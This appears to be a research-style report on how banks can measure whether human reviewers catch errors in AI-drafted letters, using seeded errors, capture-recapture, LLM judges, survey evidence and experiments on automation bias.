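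Even the smaller sample is enough to tell the two banks apart. In bank B it would contain about nine errors, which would imply a detection rate of between about 6 and 20%. A few hundred re-checks are therefore enough for a bank to find out whether its review is seriously broken, but it needs far more to tell whether detection has slipped from 60 to 50%.

The re-checker makes mistakes too. If she finds only four-fifths of the errors in the work she re-checks, bank A will on average estimate that reviewers missed 64 errors instead of 80, and put its detection rate at 65%. She will probably miss fewer if she starts from the contract.

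### Planting errors in the queue

A seeded error is a known error that the bank places in the review queue to see whether the reviewer catches it. Because the bank already knows the right answer, it doesn't have to search thousands of good letters for a few bad ones. If reviewers catch 60 of 100 seeded errors, the 95% interval for their detection rate on errors of that kind is about 50% to 69%.

The interval is reasonably narrow for a whole team but too wide for judging individual reviewers. If ten reviewers each receive ten seeded errors and one of them catches six, the interval for her catch rate runs from about 31% to 83%. Ranking reviewers by these results would mostly reflect luck.

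Seeding errors doesn't measure false alarms. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) acknowledges this limit in its own test, which planted errors in psychology papers for AI systems to find. A bank can get the false alarm rate from the drafts its reviewers changed. It should also expect difficulty in making the planted errors hard enough to find. The first 100 in the psychology test were so basic that the AI systems found them too easily for the results to separate good systems from bad ones. To make harder errors, the developers had to delete text from the papers as well as insert mistakes. In a bank, the removal of a client's need for £40,000 from a meeting summary would be harder to spot than an extra zero in a balance.

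If a reviewer approves a seeded letter during live work, the software must stop it before it reaches the customer.

#### The precedent in airport screening

Airports have long tested people in this way. Threat image projection, which many countries require, inserts pre-recorded X-ray images of guns, knives or bombs into the images of passengers' real bags. The screener decides whether the bag contains a threat, and the system then gives feedback on the projected item. It also records the share of projected threats each screener finds. Under EU rules, many airports retrain screeners whose share falls below a minimum, and those screeners can return only after passing a test.

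Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, studied a European airport where screeners found 88% of the threats projected into X-ray images. They asked 51 professional screeners to rate how realistic 600 of the images were. By these ratings, 34% of images were unrealistic in some way, after correction for how the sample was drawn. Some threats seemed to pass through other objects. Others lay where no terrorist would put them, such as a gun on top of a small purse. The problem affected 65% of images with the threat among loose items in a tray, but only 8% of those with the threat inside a bag.

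Unrealistic threats should be easier to find than real ones, so the 88% probably overstates how many real threats the screeners would catch. Screeners might also learn to search for signs of an artificial image instead of weapons. Comparisons between screeners are more reliable, because those who do well on projected threats also do better in a separate certification test. For a bank, seeded errors are therefore a better guide to whether a team has improved since last month than to the exact share of real errors it catches.

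#### Why rare errors escape

Airports also use projected threats because people tend to miss what they seldom see, a tendency psychologists call the prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) showed this in laboratory searches in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*. When they cut the share of images containing a target from 50% to 1%, misses rose from 7% to 30%, according to the summary in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

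The main cause seems to be a change in the criterion. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much less willing to say that one was present, but their sensitivity did not change reliably. Professionals did not differ reliably from novices. Small studies tended to report the largest shifts, so the average shift may be too high, but the direction was consistent. Most of the low-prevalence conditions had targets in 2 to 5% of cases, close to the 2% in the example banks.

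Attention also matters. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) measured how often 60 volunteers' minds wandered as they searched for common or rare targets. They attribute most misses of rare targets to mind wandering.

All of these experiments involve looking at images. The effect could be smaller when reviewers compare a letter with a contract, particularly if the procedure requires them to look up every fee. If the effect does carry over, reviewers will catch a smaller share of errors as the model improves. Suppose bank A's error rate falls from 2% to 0.2%, so only 20 drafts are wrong, and its reviewers become more reluctant to make changes, altering just 0.5% of correct drafts. With d′ still at 2.3, they would now catch about 41% of errors instead of 60%. Customers would still gain, since about 12 wrong letters would go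 out instead of 80, but the bank could no longer rely on the old detection rate.

#### How to seed

The share of drafts that are wrong affects how reviewers behave, so seeding can change the detection rate it is meant to measure. Adding 100 wrong letters to bank A's 10,000 raises that share from 2% to about 3%, which is unlikely to change reviewers' behavior much. Adding 1,000 would raise it to 11%, and the bank might then record a higher detection rate that would fall again once the seeding stopped.

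In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) asked 290 people on a medical labelling platform to pick out cancerous blood cells. A third of the images had known answers, and people received feedback on those. Cancerous cells always appeared in 20% of the other images. When the team raised the share of cancerous cells among the known images from 20% to 50%, people missed fewer cancerous cells among the other images but raised more false alarms.

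Researchers disagree about whether this makes reviewers better at catching errors or only quicker to object. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) compared two ways of using the same amount of work. In one, two people searched each image. In the other, one person searched each image and used the time saved to search extra images that always contained a target, which raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%. Hits and false alarms both tended to rise with the extra images. The two experiments found no convincing gain in d′, a measure of how well people tell images with a target from those without, but each had only seven pairs of initial searchers.

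Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, report a more favourable result. They added extra targets, followed by feedback, to a task in which people searched for letters. In an experiment that tracked eye movements, people found 75.6% of the real targets when the extra ones were included and 68.0% when they were not. False alarms did not rise significantly, and Becker and colleagues conclude that people had learned where to look. But false alarms were rare from the start, so it is hard to rule out a small change in how willing people were to report a target.

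The more important finding for a bank is that the benefit was limited to the kind of target that was added. In another of the experiments, volunteers looked for either a T or an O. When all the extra targets were the same letter, volunteers got better at detecting that letter but not the other. A bank that seeds only wrong fees should therefore expect its reviewers to get better at catching wrong fees but not missing clauses.

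Rare kinds of error need particular care because reviewers may be more likely to miss them. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a baggage-screening game in which players found 92% of forbidden items that appeared in more than 1% of cases, but only 27% of those that appeared in less than 0.15%. If ten of bank A's 200 wrong drafts leave out a warning, that error appears in 0.1% of all its drafts. Reviewers could catch 60% of the wrong drafts overall and still miss nearly all of those ten.

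The best errors to plant are therefore real ones, taken from the bank's re-checks and complaints and put into otherwise ordinary drafts. A second person should first check that each one looks natural and is actually wrong. Some should also go into simple letters, since reviewers who find planted errors only in complicated cases may stop reading the simple ones. Riz à Porta and colleagues give the same advice about trays.

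Reviewers should know that the bank plants errors, but not which drafts contain them. The bank should also choose carefully which decisions to give feedback on. Caruso and colleagues found that people became even more reluctant to report rare targets when they were told after every image whether they had been right. A reviewer in bank A who received such feedback would be told she was right about 97 times in 100, mostly for approving correct letters. The bank can avoid this by giving her feedback only on seeded errors, although she would also learn a little from each message about what those errors look like.

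### Two reviewers who work apart

A bank can also have two people review the same drafts without seeing each other's answers. It can then use the overlap in their findings to estimate how many errors both missed. This method is called capture-recapture, after the way ecologists estimate the number of fish by marking and releasing one catch, then counting the marked fish in the next.

Suppose bank A's first reviewer finds 120 errors and the second finds 110, of which 66 are the same. The second reviewer has found 66 of the first one's 120 errors, or 55%. If he finds 55% of all errors, his 110 must be 55% of the total, so the total is 200. In general:

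Estimated errors = errors found by the first reviewer × errors found by the second ÷ errors found by both

Here the estimated total is 120 × 110 ÷ 66 = 200 errors. Together the two found 164 different errors, which leaves about 36 that neither found.

The estimate is right only if the two reviewers miss errors independently. In practice, some errors are hard for everyone to catch. Suppose 50 of the 200 errors are omissions that neither reviewer can detect from the documents on the screen. The reviewers still find 120 and 110 errors, but all of these come from the other 150, so the overlap will be about 88. The formula then gives 120 × 110 ÷ 88 = 150, which leaves out the 50 omissions. The bank would believe that its first reviewer catches 80% of errors when she catches 60%.

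Chen and Howe cite earlier work by Wolfe and others in which two people searching the same images tended to miss the same targets. In an experiment with students that Epping and colleagues reanalysed, individuals missed 51% of cancerous cells when only 10% of images contained them. Taking the majority vote of seven people slightly increased the miss rate, because most voters made the same mistakes. A bank would do better to hold back any letter that either reviewer doubts. In bank A, this would catch 164 of the 200 errors if the reviewers' misses were independent, and 142 if both missed the same 50 omissions.

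Having two reviewers check 10,000 letters is expensive, but a small trial gives an unstable estimate. A sample of 1,000 letters would contain about 20 errors. If one reviewer found 12 errors and the other found 11, the estimated total would be 17 if they had eight in common, but 26 if they had five in common.

### A language model as the yardstick

An LLM-as-judge can read every approved draft, which human checkers could not do at a reasonable cost. But when a bank uses one to grade reviewers, any errors it misses make the reviewers look better than they are.

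*To Err Is Human* (2025) used an LLM checker to look for objective mistakes in published AI research. People examined 316 possible mistakes it had flagged in 60 papers and confirmed 263, or 83%. But when the researchers planted 90 mistakes, the checker found only 60% of them. It did best on formulas, at 67%, and worst on cross-references, at 54%.

If a judge found 48 of the 80 errors that bank A's reviewers had missed, or 60%, the bank would calculate the reviewers' detection rate as 120 ÷ 168, or 71%, instead of the true 60%. The bank could correct for this by testing the judge on planted errors and dividing 48 by the share it finds, 0.6 in this case. The correction works only if the judge is as good at finding real errors as planted ones.

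False flags would be a bigger nuisance in a bank than in the research papers because few approved drafts contain errors, while each paper contained several. If the judge wrongly flagged 1% of bank A's correct approved drafts, it would produce 96 false flags alongside the 48 real errors. Someone would have to check each of the 144 flags against the contract before counting it as an error the reviewer missed.

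*How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* found little correlation between the errors that different models caught, so pooling several judges' answers may catch more errors than relying on one judge. All the judges may still miss some kinds of error. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports that showing LLM overseers a record of the procedure behind an output shifts their decision criterion, or how strict they are. If a bank changes what it shows the judge, its reviewers' scores may therefore change even if the reviewers work exactly as before.

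### Reading times and complaints

Most review software already records how long each draft stays open. A very short time can prove that a check did not happen. If opening a contract and finding the fee takes at least a minute, a reviewer who approves a letter in ten seconds has not checked the letter's fee against the contract.

A long review time proves much less, since the reviewer may be on the telephone or thinking about something else. In Becker and colleagues' eye-tracking experiment, detection improved although people spent no longer on images without a target. Chen and Howe cite earlier evidence that making people search longer did not reduce misses in a difficult task. If managers set a minimum reading time, staff can meet it by leaving letters open. Reviewers are less likely to open the contract at the right page by accident, so a bank can record whether they opened it and at which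 page.

Complaints are valuable because they come from outside the bank, but counting them can mislead. Suppose reviewers at two banks each check 200 wrong letters. Reviewers at bank A catch 60% of them and reviewers at bank B catch 10%, so 80 wrong letters reach customers of bank A and 180 reach customers of bank B. If one in five of these letters leads to a complaint at bank A and one in ten at bank B, the banks receive 16 and 18 complaints, despite the large difference in detection rates. Complaints also arrive months late, when the bank may have changed both the model and the team. They are most useful for showing which kinds of error get through, so that the bank can look for more of them and deliberately add similar errors to test reviewers.

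### When professional judgement is enough

Few banks use measures like these, and some have good reasons. If 2% of AI-drafted credit applications contain a serious error, a team that reviews 40 a year will see fewer than one such application a year on average. Planting 100 errors to get a usable detection rate would give the team more false applications than real ones. A senior credit officer will learn more by working through five applications from the original accounts, because she can see how each reviewer reached the answer.

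A single detection rate can also mislead when the mix of errors changes. Suppose a team catches 90% of wrong fees and 20% of missing warnings. If wrong fees make up four-fifths of the errors it reviews, its detection rate is 76%. If the model then gets better at fees and the two kinds of error become equally common, the rate falls to 55%, even though the reviewers are as careful as before. Measuring a separate rate for each kind would solve this, but would take a hundred or so seeded errors for each. An experienced team leader may already know, without measuring, that her staff are good at fees and weak on warnings.

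Some outputs have no agreed right answer. Two competent advisers might disagree about whether a meeting summary gives enough weight to a client's worries. Even when an error is certain, people may differ on how much it matters. In *To Err Is Human*, people and the AI checker each picked out the more substantive of the 263 confirmed mistakes. Between them they picked 100, but both picked only 62 of these. A detection rate for substantive errors would therefore depend heavily on who decided which errors were substantive.

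Staff can also learn to meet a target without reviewing carefully. A target for overrides encourages needless edits, and a target for catching seeded errors encourages reviewers to look for whatever distinguishes those errors from real ones. A manager who talks to the team and reads its work is more likely to notice this than one who relies on a dashboard built on the same target. The bank can reduce the incentive by using override and detection rates to fix the process and leaving them out of bonus decisions.

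Judgement is particularly good at finding faults in the design of a review. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) lists preconditions for monitoring an AI system, including that the relevant evidence is available to the person in time and that she is able to notice it. If a reviewer cannot check fees because she has no access to contracts, the bank can discover this by sitting with her for an hour, without testing a sample of 500 letters.

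It can also be enough for routine operation if an experienced person regularly checks most of the output against the source documents, or if errors cost little to correct or soon come to light by themselves, as when a wrong payment instruction fails to reconcile the next morning. The manager should still note what she looked at and found, so that someone else can question her conclusion.

Judgement is not enough when the volume is large and errors are rare and usually go unnoticed. People develop good judgement by finding out when they were wrong, but a reviewer who misses an error in a mortgage letter seldom learns of it, and neither does her manager. Suppose the team leader in each example bank reads 50 approved letters a month and never overlooks a mistake. She will find no errors in about two months out of three at bank A, and in about two months out of five at bank B, where reviewers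 catch only one error in ten. After a month with no errors, she might sincerely report that review is working, and her colleagues at either bank would have little reason to doubt her.

Judgement also cannot justify a claim about quantity, such as that reviewers catch most errors or that the bank can safely halve the number of letters they read. The bank needs a count of the errors reviewers miss to support such a claim. The team leader can produce a rough count by keeping a tally as she reads. Over a year she will read 600 letters and find about five errors in bank A or eleven in bank B. Reviewers caught 1,440 errors in bank A and 240 in bank B over the same year. Her counts are small, but comparing them with these totals is enough to tell the two banks apart.

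## What surveys show about how banks monitor their reviewers

Banks rely heavily on human review. In *Do banks still need to validate GenAI models?*, Sharma, a model risk specialist, calls it "the single most important control for mitigating risks such as hallucination". Model risk is the danger of loss from a model that is wrong or misused, and large banks have whole teams to manage it. In 2026 the trade publisher Risk.net published a study of model risk management at 44 banks, the first in its Risk Benchmarking series on the subject. Among other things, the study covers whether banks measure how well human review of generative AI works.

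### One bank in five

Only about one bank in five uses tools to formally monitor its human-in-the-loop controls, according to Risk.net's sister title WatersTechnology. Of the six global systemically important banks (G-Sibs, the very large banks on the FSB's list) that answered the question, four measure the control with indicators such as hit rates, escalations and error detection. Two challenger banks, newer firms that compete with established banks, do the same. The others rely on judgement.

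If these six banks are the one in five that measure their reviewers, about 30 of the 44 banks answered the question. The other 14 or so may have skipped it or may not use generative AI yet. If they do use it and none of them measures its reviewers, the share that does falls to 14%. The sample is also small. With 30 answers, the true share could plausibly be anywhere between 8% and 39%, even if Risk.net had drawn the banks at random from all banks. Banks with orderly controls may also have been more willing to take part, which would make the true share lower than the reported one.

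The gap between the largest banks and the rest is harder to explain by chance. Four of the six G-Sibs have indicators, compared with two of the remaining 24 or so banks. If size made no difference, the chance that four or more of the six banks with indicators would be G-Sibs is less than 1%. One likely reason for the gap is that reviewers at the largest banks handle more drafts, which makes planted errors and large samples practical. Relying on judgement may therefore be sensible for some of the banks that do so.

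A bank that says it monitors its reviewers by "judgement" could mean that a team leader compares fifty approved letters with the contracts every month, or only that nobody has complained. Risk.net reserves the full survey results for subscribers, and its public summary mentions "a further six banks" without describing what they do. If those six check samples by hand, for instance, the split between measurement and judgement is less sharp than the headline suggests.

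The public summary does not define "hit rate" either. In signal detection theory, the term is another name for the detection rate. Teams that investigate fraud alerts often use it for the share of alerts that turn out to be justified, and a manager might also use it for how often reviewers change anything at all. The two example banks from the previous section, each with 200 wrong drafts among 10,000, show how much depends on the definition:

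| Possible meaning of "hit rate" | Bank A | Bank B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of wrong drafts that reviewers catch | 60% | 10% |
| Share of reviewers' changes that were needed | 40% | 7% |
| Share of all drafts that reviewers change | 3% | 3% |

A bank that used the last definition would see no difference between the two teams. Escalations, the cases that reviewers pass to a specialist, are just as hard to interpret, because they increase when reviewers become more careful but also when the drafts get worse or when busy staff pass on work they could do themselves. "Error detection" could be a rate or a count, and a count means little without the total number of errors.

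The survey may also miss some of the measurement banks do. Model risk teams deal mainly with models, while a quality team in the business line often samples calls and letters. If the two teams don't share results, a model risk manager may report no formal monitoring in a bank that has it. This is plausible because *Model Risk*, Risk.net's index of the series, reports that most banks in the study have set up AI governance committees but ownership is fragmented. Risk.net's separate 2026 study of operational risk at 61 banks, summarised in *Op Risk Benchmarking 2024*, also found fragmented accountability for AI risk, and most of those banks were short of controls to contain it.

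### Logs and what they allow a bank to measure

A bank needs a record of what the model wrote to work out how many errors its reviewers caught. A third of the banks in the study keep no logs for generative AI, according to WatersTechnology's *A third of banks do not maintain logs for GenAI models*. Roughly half, including three G-Sibs, keep logs but use them mainly for audit or to investigate after something has gone wrong. Only one firm, a specialist European lender, records and reviews every prompt and output of its live models. Larger firms tend to focus their log reviews on higher-risk uses.

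Suppose bank A saves only the letters it sends. A colleague compares a month's letters with the contracts and finds that 80 of the 10,000 state the wrong fee. The bank now knows that 0.8% of its letters are wrong, but it can't tell how many wrong drafts its reviewers caught. The same 80 letters would remain if reviewers had caught 120 of 200 wrong drafts, a detection rate of 60%, or nine of 89, a detection rate of 10%.

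A bank cannot reliably recreate missing drafts by asking the model again. The answers may differ, and without logs the bank may not have the prompts.

As well as logging prompts and outputs, a bank needs to record what the reviewer did with each output and link the two records. Without that link, the European lender could find out how often its models make mistakes but not how often its staff notice them. WatersTechnology mentions only prompts and outputs, so it is unclear whether the lender can calculate a detection rate.

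Banks that keep logs mainly for audit can also use them to check past reviews, provided the logs are complete and include the reviewers' decisions. For example, a bank could draw 500 approved drafts from the logs and check them against the contracts. A bank without logs could start planting errors in drafts to test its reviewers, but it would have no way to find out how they performed last year.

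Four of the six G-Sibs use indicators to measure human review, and three G-Sibs use their logs mainly for audit or investigation. If the same six banks answered both questions, at least one does both. That bank may count escalations in its workflow software, or test reviewers in a way that doesn't require continuous log reviews. Either would count as formal monitoring, but a count of escalations would reveal far less about missed errors.

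### Before launch and after

More banks use automated tests on their models than use tools to monitor their reviewers. Almost a third have partly automated their testing of generative AI, according to *Banks are automating GenAI testing, but scope varies widely*, though few use an LLM-as-judge to help approve a model without a person's sign-off.

A bank that has kept no drafts from live use can still use tests of the model to roughly estimate the share of errors its reviewers catch. If 2% of drafts in the tests are wrong, and a re-check finds that 0.8% of the letters sent are wrong, the bank would estimate that reviewers caught 1.2 of every 2 errors, or 60%. This estimate may be too high, because banks often choose difficult cases for tests. If only 1% of live drafts are wrong, the reviewers caught 20% of the errors.

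In the *Model Risk* index, Risk.net describes strong checks before deployment but ad hoc escalation afterwards when a model breaches its limits, even at some large lenders. Many banks also have no documented plan for what to do if one of their Tier 1 models, the ones they class as most important, fails.

Lack of staff may partly explain this. Model risk teams have taken on more AI work without more resources, and banks say that lower-risk models receive too much review. The number of models ranges from 25 to 74 at some banks to between 2,500 and 4,999 at one American G-Sib. A team that is struggling to validate its models is unlikely to take on testing the mortgage staff as well.

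British financial firms also report more checks on AI before launch than after it. The Bank of England ran *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), the fourth survey of its kind, with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises how financial firms treat their customers. Of the 196 firms that answered, 86% use AI. The law firm Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) reports that human approval, review before deployment and checks on suppliers were widespread, but ongoing monitoring and periodic review were significantly less common.

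The survey is good evidence that firms check less after launch than before, but weak evidence about whether they test their human review. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) describes the same contrast more narrowly, as one between data-risk controls before deployment and monitoring afterwards. "Human approval" may then mean that a manager approved the system before launch, not that an employee reads each output.

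The same survey shows more clearly how much firms depend on people. Among the 105 firms that completed the full questionnaire, 80% had deployed AI agents, mostly to support decisions that people make and carry out. Only 2% had agents with broad autonomy. Neither summary mentions whether the firms test how well those people catch the agents' errors.

Legal 500 reports that 81% of firms relied on vendor assurance and contracts for highly material systems from outside vendors. A vendor may be able to vouch for the model, but it cannot know whether a bank employee opens the relevant contract before approving a letter.

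These results cover financial firms in general and only those that took part. The comparison with 2024, when 75% of firms used AI, also needs care because the respondents and the scope of the questions changed. Finextra's *AI adoption in UK FS sector grows but understanding lags* reports 118 respondents in 2024.

### Surveys of AI governance in general

Several other surveys from 2026 seem at first to address the same question. Companies that sell banks software or advice produced most of them. Wolters Kluwer, a compliance software firm, surveyed staff at American banks for its *AI Risk and Governance Index* (2026). IT-Online's *Banks expect to hand decisions to AI* (2026) covers a survey by the research firm FT Longitude with SAS and Microsoft. ProSight Financial Association's *AI in Risk Management* reports the views of chief risk officers. The consultancy Deloitte grades banks on its own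 index in *Banking on trust*. Moody's summarises a survey it ran with Risk.net, separate from the study of 44 banks, in *The evolving model risk management landscape in banking*.

| Survey | Who answered or took part | Subject | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wolters Kluwer | 230 US banking professionals | Greatest human-related risk to their AI safety framework, out of four | 34% chose automation bias |
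| IT-Online | 300 banking leaders in 31 countries | AI governance and monitoring | 18% have fully operational, embedded governance; 19% track model drift in real time |
| ProSight Financial Association | Chief risk officers | State of their AI governance and approvals framework | 12% called it "highly developed" |
| Deloitte | Banks worldwide | Maturity of AI governance | 13% "optimised"; 10% effectively ad hoc |
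| Moody's | 79 leaders in model risk management | Maturity of governance frameworks | 52% to 67% mature, depending on the type of bank |

None of these results shows whether a bank tests its reviewers. The figures of 12 to 19% don't confirm Risk.net's one in five, because they measure different things. A bank could continuously track drift, a gradual change in how well a model performs, and never check whether employees read the drafts. Another bank could have excellent data on its reviewers and still answer that its governance is not yet fully embedded.

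More than half of Moody's respondents report mature frameworks, several times the share in the ProSight and Deloitte results. The gap shows how much the wording of survey questions matters. Moody's respondents were describing how they manage models in general, with features such as a central inventory and independent validation. A bank can do both well and still have little experience with staff who check text from an LLM.

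About half of the chief risk officers in the ProSight survey regard the use of AI without adequate verification as a top AI-related risk. ProSight presents human oversight partly as a response to immature governance, and one risk officer at a large bank wants a human in the loop so that staff don't use AI "blindly". This makes sense as a stopgap, but a bank with immature governance is also less likely to have written down what reviewers should check, or to have assigned anyone to find out whether they check it.

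The people responsible for controls may not know about some review steps. In the survey by FT Longitude, SAS and Microsoft, 92% of respondents said their bank had at least one LLM that staff had developed or were running outside formal governance. The figure deserves caution because SAS sells software for governing AI, and because a bank would count even if its only such LLM was one team's harmless experiment. Still, a bank can hardly test the review of a system that is missing from its records.

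#### Automation bias as an opinion

Wolters Kluwer comes closest to asking about the reviewers. In April 2026 it asked respondents which human factor posed the greatest risk to their AI safety framework. Automation bias was the most common answer at 34%, followed by misaligned incentives at 27%, a lack of skills at 21% and the use of unapproved AI tools at 17%.

Respondents had to pick one of the four, so the result shows which worry ranks highest but not how serious they think it is. The percentages correspond to 78 people for automation bias and 62 for incentives. Wolters Kluwer emphasizes that automation bias has "overtaken" incentives since its previous survey, but if the two worries were equally common among bank staff, a gap at least this large would appear by chance about one time in five.

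A substantial minority of respondents ranked deference to AI as the top human risk. Their answers cannot show how often reviewers defer, because Wolters Kluwer did not ask whether anybody had measured it. They are still informative, because many respondents work in compliance, credit risk or model risk and have seen reviews at first hand.

#### A headline about kill switches

In June 2026, American Banker's *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting* turned another answer from the same survey into a much stronger claim. The survey asked respondents where their institution was *least prepared* for an AI incident. Reporting AI failures to regulators drew 38% of answers and kill switches, which shut down a faulty model, drew 34%, together 72%. A respondent whose bank had a well-rehearsed kill switch could still have chosen that answer if the bank was even better prepared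 in the other three areas. The 72% also counts people, several of whom may work for the same bank.

The survey by FT Longitude, SAS and Microsoft found that 42% of banks lack defined kill switches. Kill switches matter most for human-on-the-loop monitoring, but the person watching also has to notice that something is wrong. Sultan Meghji of the consultancy Frontier Foundry told American Banker that most institutions have not defined what abnormal behaviour looks like, so nobody would use the switch until the damage was done.

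Other survey results are either too broad or not public. In Qorus' *Financial services firms need to tighten risk controls as AI usage climbs*, 31% of European financial firms report gaps in their AI controls, but a missing policy and an untested reviewer could both count as gaps. A June report from ORX, an association of financial firms that works on operational risk, may be more useful (ORX, 2026). It covers governance and risk metrics, based on survey answers from more than 30 institutions and discussions with 160 risk professionals at 66 firms, but ORX shares the results only with members and subscribers.

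### What banks' own answers can establish

Suppose the two example banks had answered Risk.net's questionnaire, and both had dashboards with indicators for human review. Both would count among the one in five, although reviewers catch 60% of errors in bank A and 10% in bank B. A small lender with no indicators would count among the banks that rely on judgement, even if it employed two experienced clerks who opened every contract and caught nearly every error.

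A bank's answer therefore shows whether it has a method for learning about its reviewers, but very little about how good they are. Such a method matters because bank B can discover its problem only if somebody looks for it. The dashboard will help only if it shows the detection rate and not just how many drafts reviewers change.

The finding that most banks lack formal monitoring is probably more reliable than any conclusion about the quality of the monitoring at the other six. Few people gain by reporting that their bank does not measure a control it depends on, while a manager who has set up a dashboard has an interest in calling it effective. The main reservation is that model risk teams may not know about checks elsewhere in the bank.

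Future surveys could provide more information if they included questions about how many known errors a bank put in front of its reviewers in the past year, how many of those the reviewers caught, and what the bank changed afterwards. A bank that had planted errors could give figures, but a bank that only counts approvals would have to leave the answers blank. Comparing banks would still require some information about how hard the errors were to find.

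## What controlled experiments show about reviewers

Researchers can count reviewers' misses in an experiment because they decide in advance which AI outputs will be wrong. A bank that has never counted its reviewers' misses cannot report them in a survey. Researchers usually assign people to groups at random, give each group different AI output or different help, and compare the results. Random assignment makes it unlikely that one group does better only because its members were more careful to begin with.

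Many experiments measure the quality of the final decision, not whether reviewers noticed the AI's error. Suppose researchers gave one group of mortgage reviewers correct draft letters and another group drafts with the wrong fee, then counted how many final letters were correct. The difference between the groups would show how much harm the wrong drafts did. But a reviewer who spotted the wrong fee and then misread the fee table would count the same as one who noticed nothing. To measure detection, the researchers would also have to ask each reviewer whether the draft contained an error.

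### Bank staff with fair and unfair recommendations

The Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's research service, recruited 1,411 professionals in Germany and Italy in the summer of 2023 for an experiment reported in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues). Of these, 705 worked in banking and the rest in human resources.

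The team first asked 528 members of the public to play the applicants. In the lending task, each received 100 tokens, worth €4.30, which grew to 300. They could return as many tokens as they liked to the lender, and returned 108 on average. In the hiring task, they added up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes. The team used the results to train conventional models, rather than LLMs, to predict who would do well. The "generic" version used the applicant's age, education, income, interview score, gender and nationality, while the "fair" version left out gender and nationality.

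Each professional then saw 12 pairs of applicants and picked one from each pair. About a third of the professionals had no AI, a third had the fair model, and a third had the generic one. Those with AI saw a grade for each applicant and for each characteristic. The bank staff earned whatever one of their chosen borrowers had returned, so they had a little money at stake.

Without AI, the professionals tended to favour women. They showed no such preference when using the fair model, and favoured men when using the generic one. The generic model also shifted choices against Italians. The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair model than the generic one, even though the team had told users of the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

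Participants did not follow either model closely. When one applicant's overall grade was two points higher, they picked that applicant only about 55% of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, which is roughly the opposite of automation bias. Most participants would have earned significantly more by following the AI every time, and those with AI earned no more than those without it. Human oversight therefore removed the financial benefit of the models' predictions and did not keep out the generic model's bias.

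The experiment did not measure error detection, because choosing a man over a woman in a single pair is not identifiably an error. The bias shows only across many choices. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that judging whether a reviewer's decision is biased requires knowing what the unbiased decision would have been. People may disagree about that when fairness is at stake. The JRC result still adds to the doubts about override rates. A bank that took frequent overrides as a sign of careful review would have rated these professionals highly, although their overrides mostly lost money.

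The team also interviewed 13 participants, who saw their role as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. They wanted clearer advice on when to override the AI and feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well. The full report, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), recommends both. Both are sensible, but they come from interviews and workshops, and the experiment did not test them.

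### Auditors who discount good advice

Auditors have also distrusted good advice when AI was involved. Gies College of Business (2026) describes two experiments on auditors advised by a human specialist who uses AI. In one, which the researchers explain in an article for the Illinois CPA Society (2026), the auditors assessed a discount rate that a client's management had proposed for valuing an asset. A lower rate makes future income worth more today, so £1 million a year for ever is worth £10 million at 10% but £12.5 million at 8%.

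In one experiment, a specialist always told auditors that management's rate was aggressive. The researchers varied how heavily the specialist relied on AI, and they asked some auditors to write about their weakest skills, which often included digital ones, and others about their strongest. According to Gies, auditors who feel that their AI skills are inadequate defensively discount good advice based on AI-generated content. A credit analyst at a bank who felt the same way might redo a sound draft from scratch. This false alarm would lose the time the tool had saved, and a count of missed errors would not include it.

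Researchers have also registered trials in which bank staff use generative AI in their own jobs. Castro (2026), in *Generative AI and Technology Adoption in Organizations*, describes one at a commercial bank that has introduced a credit-assessment tool. Half the branches, chosen at random, get an employee who helps colleagues use it. The trial measures how staff use the tool and how good their credit assessments are. *Humans + AI in Commercial Banking* describes a plan to train general AI models on a bank's past lending data and give randomly selected loan officers access to the resulting assistant. Both trials could show whether loan officers make better decisions. To measure how many of the AI's errors the officers catch, the researchers would also need to determine which of its answers were wrong.

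In a third planned study, *How Does Generative AI Automation Affect Auditors' Motivation and Judgment Quality?*, Holmstrom and Peters predict that auditors who automate work with generative AI will feel less motivated and show poorer judgment on a later task. If they are right, a bank could see the effect in work done without AI.

### From predictions to generated text

In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined the results of 106 experiments on people working with AI. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. Together they tended to do better than people alone when people were better at the task than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

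This is a demanding comparison, and a review can fail it and still be worth having. Suppose an AI system gets 98% of mortgage letters right, an expert writing from scratch gets 99% right, and the same expert reviewing AI drafts gets 98.8% right. The combination is less accurate than the expert alone, but the review cuts the share of wrong letters from 2% to 1.2%, a 40% reduction, at a fraction of the cost of writing each letter by hand.

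Researchers have since run trials with LLMs in which they insert the errors themselves. Several of the clearest come from medicine.

### Physicians with wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations alongside the usual medical resources. Half the physicians got the recommendations unchanged. For the other half, the researchers deliberately put errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. Three physicians who did not know which group each participant was in scored the answers.

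| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score for diagnostic reasoning | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
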